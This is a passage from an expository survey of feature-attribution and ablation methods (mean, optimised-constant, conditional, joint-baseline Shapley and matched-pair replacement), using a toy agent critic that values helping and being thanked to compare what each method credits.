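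Li and Janson add a mathematical reason for using the mean. If everything after the removed component is linear, no other constant gives a smaller average squared change in the output. Critic A is linear, so its optimised constant is also the mean, 0.5. But later computation in most networks is far from linear, and the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute. Critic B never encountered half-help, and the mismatch between half-help and full thanks accounts for more than half of its 2.25.

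Replacing a concept with its mean also assigns zero value to any concept that is already at its average level. In the example with height and weight, the person is average in both, so both features get zero however much the model relies on them. A plan that involved the average amount of help would get no credit for helping, even if the critic scored plans on nothing else. This is reasonable for explaining why one plan scored better than most, but it misleads an investigator who wants to know what the agent values.

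Even calculating a mean takes care. Li and Janson averaged activity over 20,000 sentences, separately for each position in the sentence, but pooled the later positions. Only the longest sentences reach the last positions, so a separate mean there could be the activity from a single sentence and reveal which one it was.

### A random draw

An investigator can average the scores instead of the activity. She draws values h′ from other thoughts, inserts each into the plan and computes V(1, 1) − E[V(h′, 1)]. This matches the formula of Janzing and colleagues, and it uses only values that the concept actually takes. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends the average output as a reference because it is easier to interpret than the output for a single, possibly arbitrary input.

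An average score can hide large differences between draws. Under critic B, half the draws have h′ = 1 and leave the plan unchanged, and half have h′ = 0 and lower the score by 7. The credit is therefore 3.5, although no single draw changes the score by that amount. Half the draws also contradict the thanks still in the plan.

When the investigator replaces more than one concept, the average score can depend on whether she draws the replacements from the same thought. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product of two features that are always both 0 or both 1. The average output is 0.5 if she draws the features together and 0.25 if she draws them separately. For critic B, drawing h and t together gives an average score of 2, which leaves 2 points of the plan's score to divide between the concepts. Drawing them separately adds the two mismatched states and lowers the average to −0.5,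 which leaves 4.5 points. Critic A's average score is 2 either way.

### The optimised constant

Li and Janson proposed a fourth replacement in 2024. They wanted to know how well a network could still do a task without a given component, and argued that the answer should use the replacement that does the least damage. Their optimal ablation replaces the component's activity with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

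where M(X) is the network's normal output for the input X, M(X, a) is its output when the component has the value a, and L measures the difference between the two. In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks.

They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might insert, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. For critic B, with the squared change in score as the loss, always inserting 0 gives an average loss of 24.5 over the training thoughts, and always inserting 1 gives 4.5. Inserting 0 or 1 at random with equal probability gives 14.5. The best constant, 0.7, gives about 1.1.

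Li and Janson used this minimum as the benchmark when they attributed most of the damage from the usual replacements in GPT-2 small to spoofing. The gap is even larger when averaged over all components than it is for the median component. The average loss was 0.0035 for the best constant, 0.0584 for zero, 0.0405 for the mean and 0.0559 for a random draw.

Some spoofing can remain, because a component that always carries precise information may have no value that stands for "unknown". Li and Janson also admit that an optimised constant might activate a mechanism that the network did not previously rely on for the task, although they think a network is unlikely to have many such mechanisms.

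Using the method to assign credit within one plan creates another problem. The loss counts a rise and a fall in the score equally, and the search chooses one constant by trading off these changes across all the training thoughts. For critic B, the constant 0.7 lowers the score by 1.05 for both the plan with help and the empty thought (0, 0). The formula therefore gives h the same credit whether or not the thought contains help. Li and Janson designed the method to measure a component's average importance for a task, and it does that well, but it does not measure how much helping added to a particular plan.

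### Later tests

The follow-up work mostly concerns circuits. To test whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives, so the result depends on what they replace the ablated parts with. Li and Janson had reported that optimised constants made small circuits look much better. With 1,000 connections intact in GPT-2 small, the best circuit's loss with optimised constants was 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with random draws.

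Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found less of an advantage for optimised constants in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind. They used different replacements to search for circuits and measured how far each circuit's behaviour departed from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. On the task about Mary and John, GPT-2 small scored 0.30 with optimised constants and 0.29 with the mean. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Qwen-2.5 scored 0.11 with optimised constants and 0.21 with the mean. Replacement with activity from a matched input did better than both, scoring 0.03 on the first task and 0.07 on the second.

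The comparison favoured circuits found with matched inputs. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with matched inputs, so they expected those circuits to do better. To save computation, they also optimised the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson recommend optimising them together with the circuit. But the computation required is itself a drawback, since Mueller and colleagues report that optimal ablation becomes impractical as models grow.

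Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, raise a different concern. GPT-2 small occasionally chooses the wrong name, and a good explanation of its behaviour should account for those errors as well as for its successes. They tested a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand:

| Replacement outside the circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
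|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activity from a matched sentence with other names | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimised constant | 100.0% | 10.0% |

The optimised constant preserved the model's correct answers best and its errors worst. A plausible reason is that the search minimises average loss and the model is usually right, so the search favours constants that suit ordinary sentences. This would be a serious fault when studying a single unusual plan, because the replacement could erase whatever made the plan unusual.

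However, much of the low agreement was due to the circuit itself. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted parts and kept the mean as the replacement for the rest, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on a new set of sentences. Optimised constants also did not always do worst. On a second task, completing the documentation of computer code, a hand-identified circuit reproduced 42.5% of the errors with optimised constants and 35.8% with the mean. The results do not establish a general ranking of the replacements, but they show that a circuit with a low average loss can still reproduce individual decisions poorly.

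### Removing information and staying familiar

A good replacement should remove the information the concept gave the critic without creating a state so strange that the critic's response is meaningless. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) investigated whether common replacements for parts of an image can meet both requirements.

Picard and colleagues tested 11 pixel replacements on image classifiers, including zero, the mean, random noise and shuffled pixels. They used more than 15 attribution methods, each of which rated how important pixels were to a classifier's decision. For each method, they replaced the top-rated pixels step by step and recorded how quickly the classifier lost confidence, a standard test of whether a method has found the right pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. The researchers proved that this can happen even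 for a linear model, where replacing pixels with zero favours one group of methods and adding uniform noise favours another.

To explain the instability, they measured how much information each replacement removed and how strange the altered image was. The first measure was the drop in the classifier's raw class scores. The second was the distance, in the classifier's internal activity, between the altered image and its nearest neighbour among familiar images. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. Replacements that removed more information also moved the image further from familiar ones.

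Some replacements that look empty to people also carried information for the classifier. When Picard and colleagues gave it an image of only the replacement, it often predicted a class with confidence. They therefore argue that a replacement has to suit the particular model, and they optimised an image so that the activity just before the classifier's last layer was close to zero. This image was a better compromise than the others, but it did not fully remove the conflict.

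They also explain why they did not use a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the investigator removes the snow, a generative model is likely to paint in more snow, and if she removes the dog instead, it may put snow there too. The model makes the fill look natural by drawing on the rest of the image, so it can restore the information she meant to remove.

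Picard and colleagues measure removal by the drop in a classifier's scores, but the scores may fall either because the image no longer contains the evidence or because the image is so strange that the classifier responds weakly to everything. If the second effect is common, strange replacements will appear to remove more information than they do, and part of the trade-off will be an artifact of the measurement.

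Li and Janson's definition of removal avoids this difficulty. For them, a replacement removes all the information if it does not depend on the input, so 0 and 0.7 are equally good at removing h from the plan. But the altered plan is at a distance of 1 from the nearest training thought when h is 0, and only 0.3 when h is 0.7. Under this definition, the investigator can choose 0.7 to keep the plan closer to familiar states and still remove all the information.

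But she now has a different problem. The comparison is safer mainly because 0.7 is close to the plan's own value of 1, so she is comparing the plan with something more like itself. The part of critic B's credit for helping that is due to mismatch shrinks from 5 to 0.45, but the part due to lost help also shrinks, from 2 to 0.6.

### Critics that differ only on unfamiliar states

Critics A and B give the same value to every thought in training, yet zero replacement gives helping a value of 3 under one and 7 under the other. Opponents see this as a reason to reject independent replacement. Picard and colleagues attribute a version of the objection to Hase, Xie and Bansal. In this version, a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on its built-in tendencies and random starting weights, and readers don't expect an explanation to be about those.

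Janzing and colleagues do not discuss unfamiliar inputs, but their position implies that an accurate attribution should record any difference in how A and B respond when someone sets h to 0. An attribution describes the system that turns inputs into outputs, and A and B are different systems. Sundararajan and Najmi build the same idea into their axioms. By their definition, a feature counts as irrelevant only if changing it never affects the model's output, whatever values the other features have, including combinations that never occur in the data. They accept that Baseline Shapley can therefore construct unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels blacked out.

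Comparing V = 4h with V = 4t strengthens the reply. These critics also agree on every training thought, but an agent with the first would be glad to help anonymously and indifferent to thanks it had not earned, while an agent with the second would have the opposite preferences. The reason for removing a concept was to distinguish such critics, and a method that had to give the same attributions to all critics that agree in training could not do that.

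This shows that a critic's scores for unfamiliar states can contain what the investigator is looking for, but not that every such score does. Under critic B, 5 of the 7 points come from the mismatch term, and the causal argument gives no basis for separating them from the other 2, because all 7 are part of what the critic computes. Whether the 5 points belong in the answer still depends on whether the investigator wants to predict how the agent would respond to a new situation or to explain why it likes this plan.

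## Replacing the concept with what the rest of the plan implies

Other researchers think an investigator should test a critic only on states it could encounter, because its score for an impossible plan may depend more on its starting weights than on the values it learned. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend this view with mathematical arguments and experiments in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. They object that independent replacement runs a model on inputs outside this region, where its behaviour is uncontrolled, and call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem.

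This approach removes a concept by treating its value as unknown. The investigator keeps the rest of the plan, works out which values of the concept are likely given what remains, and averages the critic's scores over those values.

### Filling the gap with a likely value

For helping, conditional replacement gives the credit

A(h) = V(plan) − E[V(h′, rest) | rest],

where "rest" is everything left in the plan and h′ is a value of h drawn from its distribution given the rest.

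In the plan "help a colleague and be thanked", removing helping leaves t = 1. Every training thought with t = 1 also had h = 1, so every draw restores the original plan. Helping therefore gets a credit of 0 under both critic A (V = 3h + t) and critic B (V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)²). Thanks also gets 0 under both. If the investigator removes both concepts at once, nothing is left in the plan from which to infer their values, and the expected score drops from 4 to 2, the average over training thoughts. The pair therefore gets a credit of 2, even though each concept gets 0 when removed alone.

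Shapley values divide those 2 points between the concepts. Whichever concept comes first raises the expected score from 2 to 4, and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1 when averaged over the two orders. The shares add up to the plan's score minus the average thought's score, and the mismatch term in critic B never enters the calculation.

Independent replacement can produce odd averages by comparison. If the investigator knows only that t = 1 and draws h at random from all thoughts, critic A's average score is 2.5, even though it gave a 4 to every training thought with thanks. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) reports that Covert and his co-authors consider the conditional average the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

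### Many formulas for the same behaviour

Frye and colleagues also question whether a concept's measured value should depend on the critic's formula as much as it does under independent replacement. If d hidden factors generate the n features of the data with little noise, the features must satisfy n − d constraints. In our example, one hidden factor (whether a favour took place) generates both concepts, and the constraint is h − t = 0.

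Adding a multiple of this constraint to a critic's formula does not change any training score, so critic A, critic B and V = 4t all fit the same data. Independent replacement produces different explanations for these critics, while conditional replacement produces the same explanation for all of them because it only uses states on which they agree.

Frye and colleagues argue that the choice between independent and conditional replacement matters when somebody has a reason to hide what a model does. They trained a neural network on 1994 US census data, covering 49,000 people and 13 features, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing changes in its output when they switched the input for sex and held the other inputs fixed. The new network was equally accurate and made the same predictions as the old one for over 98.5% of the data.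 Independent replacement gave sex a value of zero on average in the new network, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

Both results describe the second network accurately. It no longer responds to the input for sex, and it still gives nearly everyone the prediction they would have received before. The zero would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether men and women get different treatment. However, she can't tell from the conditional figure whether a network uses sex directly, infers it from other features, or uses something else that varies with it.

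### Estimating the likely values

In the toy example, the value of thanks determines the value of help. For a realistic plan, the investigator has to estimate the distribution of the missing concepts, and Shapley values require an estimate for every set of concepts she might keep. With p concepts there are 2^p such sets, as *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) points out, so 20 concepts require more than a million estimates. Because of this difficulty, SHAP mainly computes independent Shapley values, and a separate package, shapr, computes conditional ones.

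The obvious method is to find every training case that matches the kept features exactly and average the model's outputs for those cases. This works with a few yes-or-no features and plenty of data. With continuous activity, probably no other thought matches the plan on even one concept. The plan then matches only itself, so the first concept in any order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every concept an equal share, whatever the critic computes. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) repeats this criticism and traces it to Sundararajan and Najmi.

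A less strict method accepts near matches. Olsen and colleagues describe a version that measures the distance between the case under study and each training case on the kept features, then takes an average that gives closer cases more weight. When the investigator keeps many features, few cases are close. She can widen the neighbourhood, but more distant cases no longer preserve the dependence between the features. If she widens it until every training case counts equally, the method becomes equivalent to independent replacement.

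Frye and colleagues instead trained a generative model to fill the gaps:

1. An encoder compresses complete cases into a few hidden numbers, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the cases from them.
2. A second encoder, which sees only the kept features, learns to guess the hidden numbers that the first would have produced.
3. To fill a gap, the investigator samples from the second encoder's guesses, decodes each sample into a complete case, and averages the model's outputs.

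Yeh and colleagues object that the decoder regenerates the whole case, including the features the investigator meant to keep, so it may change their values. For example, a plan that was supposed to keep full thanks might come out with slightly less.

To check the estimates, Frye and colleagues hid some features of real cases and measured how closely the average output given the remaining features predicted the model's output for the complete case. The table shows the mean squared errors.

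| Data | Independent replacement | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 |
| Measurements of abalone (a shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 |

Exact matches were also available for the drug survey, which had ten yes-or-no features. Using them gave an error of 0.0436, so the generative model had closed only about half the gap between independent replacement and the best possible estimate. A surrogate, a second network trained to predict the model's output directly from incomplete inputs, had a lower error than the generative model on all four datasets.

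This measure assumes the conditional view, since the true conditional average minimises it by definition. A supporter of independent replacement would not accept it as a test of attributions, just as a supporter of conditional replacement would not accept the linear weights that Janzing and colleagues used as their standard. But for anyone who has already chosen the conditional view, the measure shows how much the estimator matters.

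Olsen and colleagues compared six classes of estimator on simulated and real tabular data. They recommend assuming a standard distribution, such as a normal one, when that assumption is nearly correct. Otherwise they prefer generative models, or regression models similar in form to the model under study. An investigator is unlikely to know the distribution of an agent's thoughts in advance, so the second recommendation would usually apply. She would also have to handle more variables than a typical table of data contains, since a reward model's internal state can contain thousands of numbers.

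### Experiments with known answers

Frye and colleagues created artificial data so that they could check explanations against how they had made it. Each case had 20 features. In 99% of cases, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden variable, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They generated 10,000 cases at each of eight noise levels and trained a standard outlier detector, which classified every case correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features got the five largest Shapley values.

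Independent replacement failed on a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and on two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement failed far less often. In one outlier, independent replacement gave the seventh feature, which behaved normally, more credit than three of the five abnormal features.

The researchers traced the errors to the replacements. Combining features from different cases often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which is what the detector looks for, so it flagged many of the altered inputs as outliers even when the researchers had kept only normal features. Similarly, when an investigator removes help and leaves thanks in place, Critic B lowers the score for a contradiction that she created.

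Frye and colleagues call the independent explanations "unambiguously incorrect", which goes too far. They base the correct answer on the process that generated the data, but the detector may have used the seventh feature indirectly and still classified every case correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, have a similar problem. They trained models to perfect performance on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, and found that some attribution methods could recover the rules under specific configurations. But perfect performance does not establish how a model reaches its answers, as the critics in our example show.

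A second experiment supports a more modest conclusion. Frye and colleagues trained a model on the drug survey to predict whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more models, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These figures agreed with the original model's conditional Shapley values, averaged over people, but independent replacement gave different values.

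They also explain mathematically why this should happen. If a model's predicted probabilities are correct, its conditional average given some of the features is the probability of the outcome given those features. So the better the model, the more its conditional attributions reflect the data rather than how the model works inside. For a well-trained critic, the credit for thanks would therefore measure how well thanks predicts reward in the agent's past.

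Independent replacement can also distort averages over many cases. Frye and colleagues trained a network on the abalone data to tell older animals from younger ones using eight physical measurements, most of them weights and lengths that rise and fall together. Independent replacement gave one measurement a large negative value, as if it made the network less accurate, while the conditional values stayed positive. Their artificial example shows the same pattern, with one feature that can be read as the severity of a disease and another as the intensity of treatment. Independent replacement put too much weight on rare combinations, such as intense treatment of a mild disease, and treatment got a negative value even though it helped to predict who died.

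### Credit for a concept the critic never uses

The central objection to conditional replacement is that it can credit a concept the critic doesn't use. The previous section showed this with V = 4h, where thanks gets a Shapley value of 1. With V = 4t, helping also gets 1.

This only appears to contradict Shapley's axiom that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom applies to the game, meaning the rule that scores each incomplete plan, and not to the critic. It therefore does not guarantee that a concept the critic ignores gets nothing. In the game that conditional replacement sets up for V = 4t, helping does contribute, because the incomplete plan containing only helping scores 4 and the empty plan scores 2.

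The extra credit comes entirely from the orders in which helping is added before thanks. If the investigator removes only helping and keeps thanks in place, an unused concept gets exactly 0, because no value she draws for it can change the score. But simple conditional removal also gives 0 to a concept the critic does use whenever the rest of the plan implies it.

These results depend on how strongly the concepts are correlated. Suppose one training thought in ten now breaks the pattern, half of these with help alone and half with thanks alone, and the two ordinary thoughts remain equally common. Then h = 1 in nine out of ten thoughts where t = 1. The table gives the credits for the plan (1, 1) if each critic scores thoughts by its formula.

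| Critic | Helping, removed alone | Helping, Shapley value | Thanks, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: V = 3h + t | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B: V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)² | 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| V = 4t | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The critics now get different credits because they assign different values to thoughts that actually occur, but the differences are small. Removing helping alone gives a tenth of the credits that zero replacement gives (3, 7 and 0), since only one draw in ten changes anything. Under V = 4t, helping still gets 0.8 of the 2 points.

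Conditional credit also depends on which concepts the investigator lists, even if the critic and the plan stay the same. When V = 4t and she lists only thanks, thanks gets 2. If she adds helping, with the original perfect correlation, thanks gets 1. If she adds a third concept that always accompanies the other two, such as "the colleague smiles", each of the three gets two-thirds.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional Shapley values still gave it credit and gave the other features less.

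### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include SHAP's developers Lundberg and Lee, argue that the way to replace features depends on what the investigator wants to know. She should replace them independently if she wants to know what this particular model computes, and conditionally if she wants to know how a feature relates to the outcome. They call the first kind of attribution "true to the model" and the second "true to the data."

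Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each input equals 1 and has an average of 0. When the inputs are independent, independent and conditional replacement both credit them with 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.99, independent replacement gives the same values, but conditional replacement gives x₂ and x₃ about 2.5 each, dividing their joint contribution almost equally even though x₃ has more weight in the model.

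Chen and colleagues tested each method on a task they thought suited it. For the first task, they trained a model to predict who would default on a loan and imagined applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk. Each applicant changed up to ten features to their average values, starting with those the attribution method ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when applicants followed the independent method's ranking.

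This result follows almost directly from the test's design. The model was a logistic regression, in which the log odds of default are a weighted sum of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the credit that independent replacement gives it. The test shows that conditional credit is a poor guide to the effect of changing one input at a time, but it is not separate evidence for independent replacement.

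For the second task, they took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by independent values. If the model uses the wrong gene from a correlated group, conditional replacement still assigns some value to the right one.

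In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues also obtained this benefit by training an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Independent values then recovered more of the true genes than they had for the Lasso. Tuning the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop. So part of what looks like a disagreement over attribution can be settled while the model is being trained.

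### Editing a critic and predicting its scores

Someone who wants to edit the critic needs to know what it computes. Suppose a developer wants an agent to stop acting for thanks, and the agent's critic is V = 4t. Conditional Shapley values credit helping and thanks with 1 each, which suggests that both inputs matter. But disconnecting thanks changes the score of every plan that includes it, while disconnecting helping changes no scores. Independent replacement with random draws gives helping 0 and thanks 2, which identifies thanks as the input to change.

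Conditional replacement suits someone who wants to predict scores from partial knowledge. If an observer learns only that a plan includes helping, she should expect a score of 4 instead of 2. This prediction is right under any critic that fits the training thoughts, so she does not need to know which concept the critic uses. But it is reliable only as long as help and thanks keep occurring together. If the agent moves to an office where people help anonymously, helping will no longer predict the score under V = 4t, and she could not have foreseen this from the credit of 1.

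The investigator in our example wanted to know whether the agent would help when nobody would thank it. She cannot learn this from conditional replacement with these training data, because the method gives V = 4h and V = 4t identical credits. It avoids the critic's untested scores by leaving out the cases that would distinguish the two motives.

Predicting the critic's score is also different from predicting how well the agent will do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) applied conditional Shapley values to the value functions of reinforcement learners, which are critics in the sense used here. It drew the missing features from the states the agent visits under its current behaviour. The credits can therefore change when the agent's behaviour changes, even if the critic's weights stay the same.

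In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for reaching the goal. Moving north is the best action in all four squares outside the goal, and its value is 8 in the lower two and 9 in the upper two. If nothing is known about the agent's position, the expected value is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8, whether or not the column is known, so the row gets a credit of −0.5. But the agent would move north and earn 8 points from its square even if it could not observe the row, so the credit reflects only a change in the critic's forecast.

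The opposite happens in Beechey and colleagues' tic-tac-toe example. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its critic gives every position a value of 0. Each square on the board then gets zero credit, including the two whose marks show the agent where it must block. Other replacement methods have the same problem, because substituting one position for another of equal value can't change the score. Beechey and colleagues conclude that explaining performance instead requires measuring how the agent's results change when it has to act without a feature.

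Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice between independent and conditional replacement by rewriting a model in terms of the independent factors behind its inputs. The two methods give the same credits when the features are independent. In our example, these factors would be h + t, which is either 0 or 2, and h − t, which is always 0. Either method then credits h + t with 2 and h − t with 0, for both critics. This removes the dispute, but it can't answer the investigator's question, because h + t merges the two motives she wanted to separate.

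### Weighting each score by its probability

Yeh and colleagues looked for a compromise because they thought neither method was safe from manipulation. A developer can change independent attributions by altering a model only on unrealistic inputs. Conditional attributions have a similar weakness with rare inputs. If a concept occurs in one training thought in a thousand, an investigator who keeps that concept draws everything else from those few thoughts, so a developer can change its credit substantially by altering the critic's scores for 0.1% of cases.

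Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley, starts from a fixed reference, as Baseline Shapley does, and gives each missing concept its reference value. It then multiplies the critic's score for the resulting state by the probability of that state:

v(S) = V(x_S, x′) · p(x_S, x′),

where S is the set of kept concepts, x_S their values in the plan, and x′ the reference values of the others. An impossible state contributes nothing, however extreme the critic's score for it. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms covering both the model and the data. One of these axioms requires robustness: if two models differ only slightly once each difference is weighted by the probability of the input, then their scores for incomplete inputs must also differ only slightly.

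With (0, 0) as the reference, the plan (1, 1) has a weighted score of 4 × ½ = 2. The reference has a weighted score of 0, and so do the two mismatched states, which have zero probability. Helping and thanks each get 1 under both critic A and critic B, and the mismatch penalty has no effect.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on census data with a network they had deliberately biased by sex. They trained it further to reverse its response to sex on unrealistic inputs, while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test cases. Independent replacement now gave sex a negative value. Conditional values, estimated by sampling, fell by more than half, while the new method's value fell only slightly. The drop in the conditional values seems to conflict with what Frye and colleagues found on similar data. One possible reason is that an estimated distribution gives some probability to unrealistic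 inputs, so the network's altered outputs on those inputs still affect the conditional values.

The new method also takes less computation than some conditional methods. It needs the probability of each state, but not samples from the distribution of missing features. In an experiment with photographs, Yeh and colleagues spent about 74 seconds training a classifier to estimate these probabilities, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate that handled incomplete images.

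The drawback is that the credits no longer add up to a value in the critic's own units. They add up to the difference between two weighted scores, so they depend on how common the plan is. If "help a colleague and be thanked" made up only 1% of training thoughts, its two concepts would share 0.04 points, even though the critic still scored the plan at 4. An agent that searches for new plans will often choose one that was rare in training, and there would then be almost no credit to divide among its concepts.

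The method also fails to solve the problem of unused concepts. Its version of the dummy axiom guarantees zero credit only to a concept that affects neither the model nor the probability of the data. Under V = 4t, which does not depend on helping, helping still gets 1. Concepts can get nonzero credit even when the critic has no preferences. Suppose a critic scores every thought at 10, and training consists of four-fifths the empty thought and one-fifth the plan, help with thanks. Weighted by frequency, the scores are 8 for the empty thought and 2 for the plan, so helping and thanks each get −3 only because the plan is less common.

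The photographs show the same trade-off. Yeh and colleagues deleted the pixels each method ranked highest and measured the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area means a faster fall. The new method did best on the model's output multiplied by the probability of the image, with an area of 0.207 compared with 0.27 for Baseline Shapley, but Baseline Shapley did better on the output alone, with 0.504 compared with 0.549.

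## Comparing with a coherent plan that lacks the concept

In conditional replacement, the investigator keeps the rest of the plan and infers the missing concept from it. A third view reverses the inference. She starts from the concept's absence, works out what the rest of the plan would then contain, and compares the critic's scores for two complete plans. The credit for helping is then

A(h) = V(plan) − E[V(0, rest′) | h = 0],

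where rest′ is everything else in the plan, drawn from what is likely when the agent doesn't help.

In training, thoughts without help never included thanks, so the only coherent plan without help is (0, 0), which is worth 0. The table shows how much credit helping gets in the plan (1, 1) when the investigator removes only helping.

| Method | Plan used for comparison | A: V = 3h + t | B: V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)² | V = 4t |
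|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero replacement | (0, 1) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherent alternative | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best argument for this view is that agents choose between whole plans. An agent that decided against helping would think of doing something else, and its new plan would not include being thanked. The gap between the two plans' scores explains why the agent preferred one to the other. Both scores are also for states that occurred in training, so every critic that fits the data gives the same gap.

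But the 4 points belong to helping and thanks together. If the investigator removes thanks instead, she again arrives at (0, 0) and credits thanks with 4, so the two credits total 8 for a plan worth only 4. Under V = 4t, the method credits helping with 4 points even though the critic's value doesn't depend on helping. The method in effect compares thoughts that include help with thoughts that don't, which Janzing and colleagues warned against.

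It can also be unclear how the rest of the plan should adjust. Removing help should also remove the thanks, since there is nothing to be thanked for, but removing thanks needn't remove the help, because colleagues sometimes forget to say thank you. A world model that captured this would respond to the removal of thanks by changing the plan to (1, 0), help without thanks, which never occurred in training. The investigator then has to choose between the alternative that makes causal sense and the one the critic was trained on.

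### Plans in which help and thanks come apart

Suppose the agent had also sometimes been thanked for a favour somebody else did, and these thoughts, (0, 1), were worth 1 in training. Critic A still fits the data because it already gives them 1, but critic B gives them −3 and no longer fits. Among critics of the form V = ah + (4 − a)t − k(h − t)², only those with a + k = 3 fit, and a + k is the value zero replacement assigns to helping. Zero replacement assigns the same value with a critic of any other form that fits the data, because V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) = 4 − 1 = 3.

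The credit for thanks is still undetermined. The critic V = 2h + 2t − (h − t)² fits all three kinds of thought, and under zero replacement its credit for thanks is 3, whereas critic A's is 1. Only thoughts of help without thanks could show which credit is right.

The mismatch penalty may remain even with the extra thoughts. If undeserved thanks had been worth −3 in training, the data would have ruled out critic A and fixed the credit for helping at 7. But the agent would then have learned from its rewards to dislike taking credit for other people's work, and the 5 points for mismatch would reflect that dislike rather than an accident of its starting weights.

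When training includes these thoughts, the plans (0, 0) and (0, 1) are both familiar and both lack help. An investigator who wants to isolate helping should choose (0, 1), because it differs from the original plan only in lacking help.

### Matched pairs

Researchers who study language models usually have to construct such matches. They write a second input that differs from the first in a single respect and run the model on both. They can then compare the two outputs, or copy one component's activity from the second run into the first. Li and Janson call the second method counterfactual ablation. For the sentences about Mary and John, the second input is the same except for the names. Matched pairs are now standard enough that the organisers of a 2025 competition on finding circuits supplied a fixed second input for every example, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*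 (2025).

When the investigator compares outputs, the model has computed both internal states itself from complete inputs, whereas copying one component of the activity mixes two runs. If (0, 0) is the only available plan without help, copying h from it into (1, 1) produces (0, 1), the same state as zero replacement. The result is a coherent plan only if she copies everything that differs between the two runs.

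In practice, copying from a matched input does much less damage than copying from an arbitrary one. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 small, the best constant did 88.9% as much damage as a matched input for the median component, whereas a random sentence did several times as much damage as the best constant. Matched inputs also ranked the components' importance in nearly the same order as the best constants did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between matched inputs and setting components to zero. Li and Janson's explanation is that the two sentences share most of their words, so the copied activity conflicts with little else.

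They nevertheless raise three objections. Someone has to devise a new kind of pair for every task, which takes ingenuity and involves subjective choices. For some tasks, especially more general behaviours, suitable pairs may be impossible to find. The copied activity also still depends on the original input, so it may reveal information that the investigator meant to remove, whereas an optimised constant can't.

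### Rewriting an answer twice

For reward models, a language model can write the matched pairs. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice each cost about $60.

The rewrites also changed other things. In one test, the researchers added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Simply comparing the two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

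Reber and colleagues remedy this by rewriting the first rewrite and comparing the two. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o restored the initial vowel and kept the spelling correct, and the score was again −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore 0, as one would expect for a first letter. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing groups of reviews moved away from zero, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

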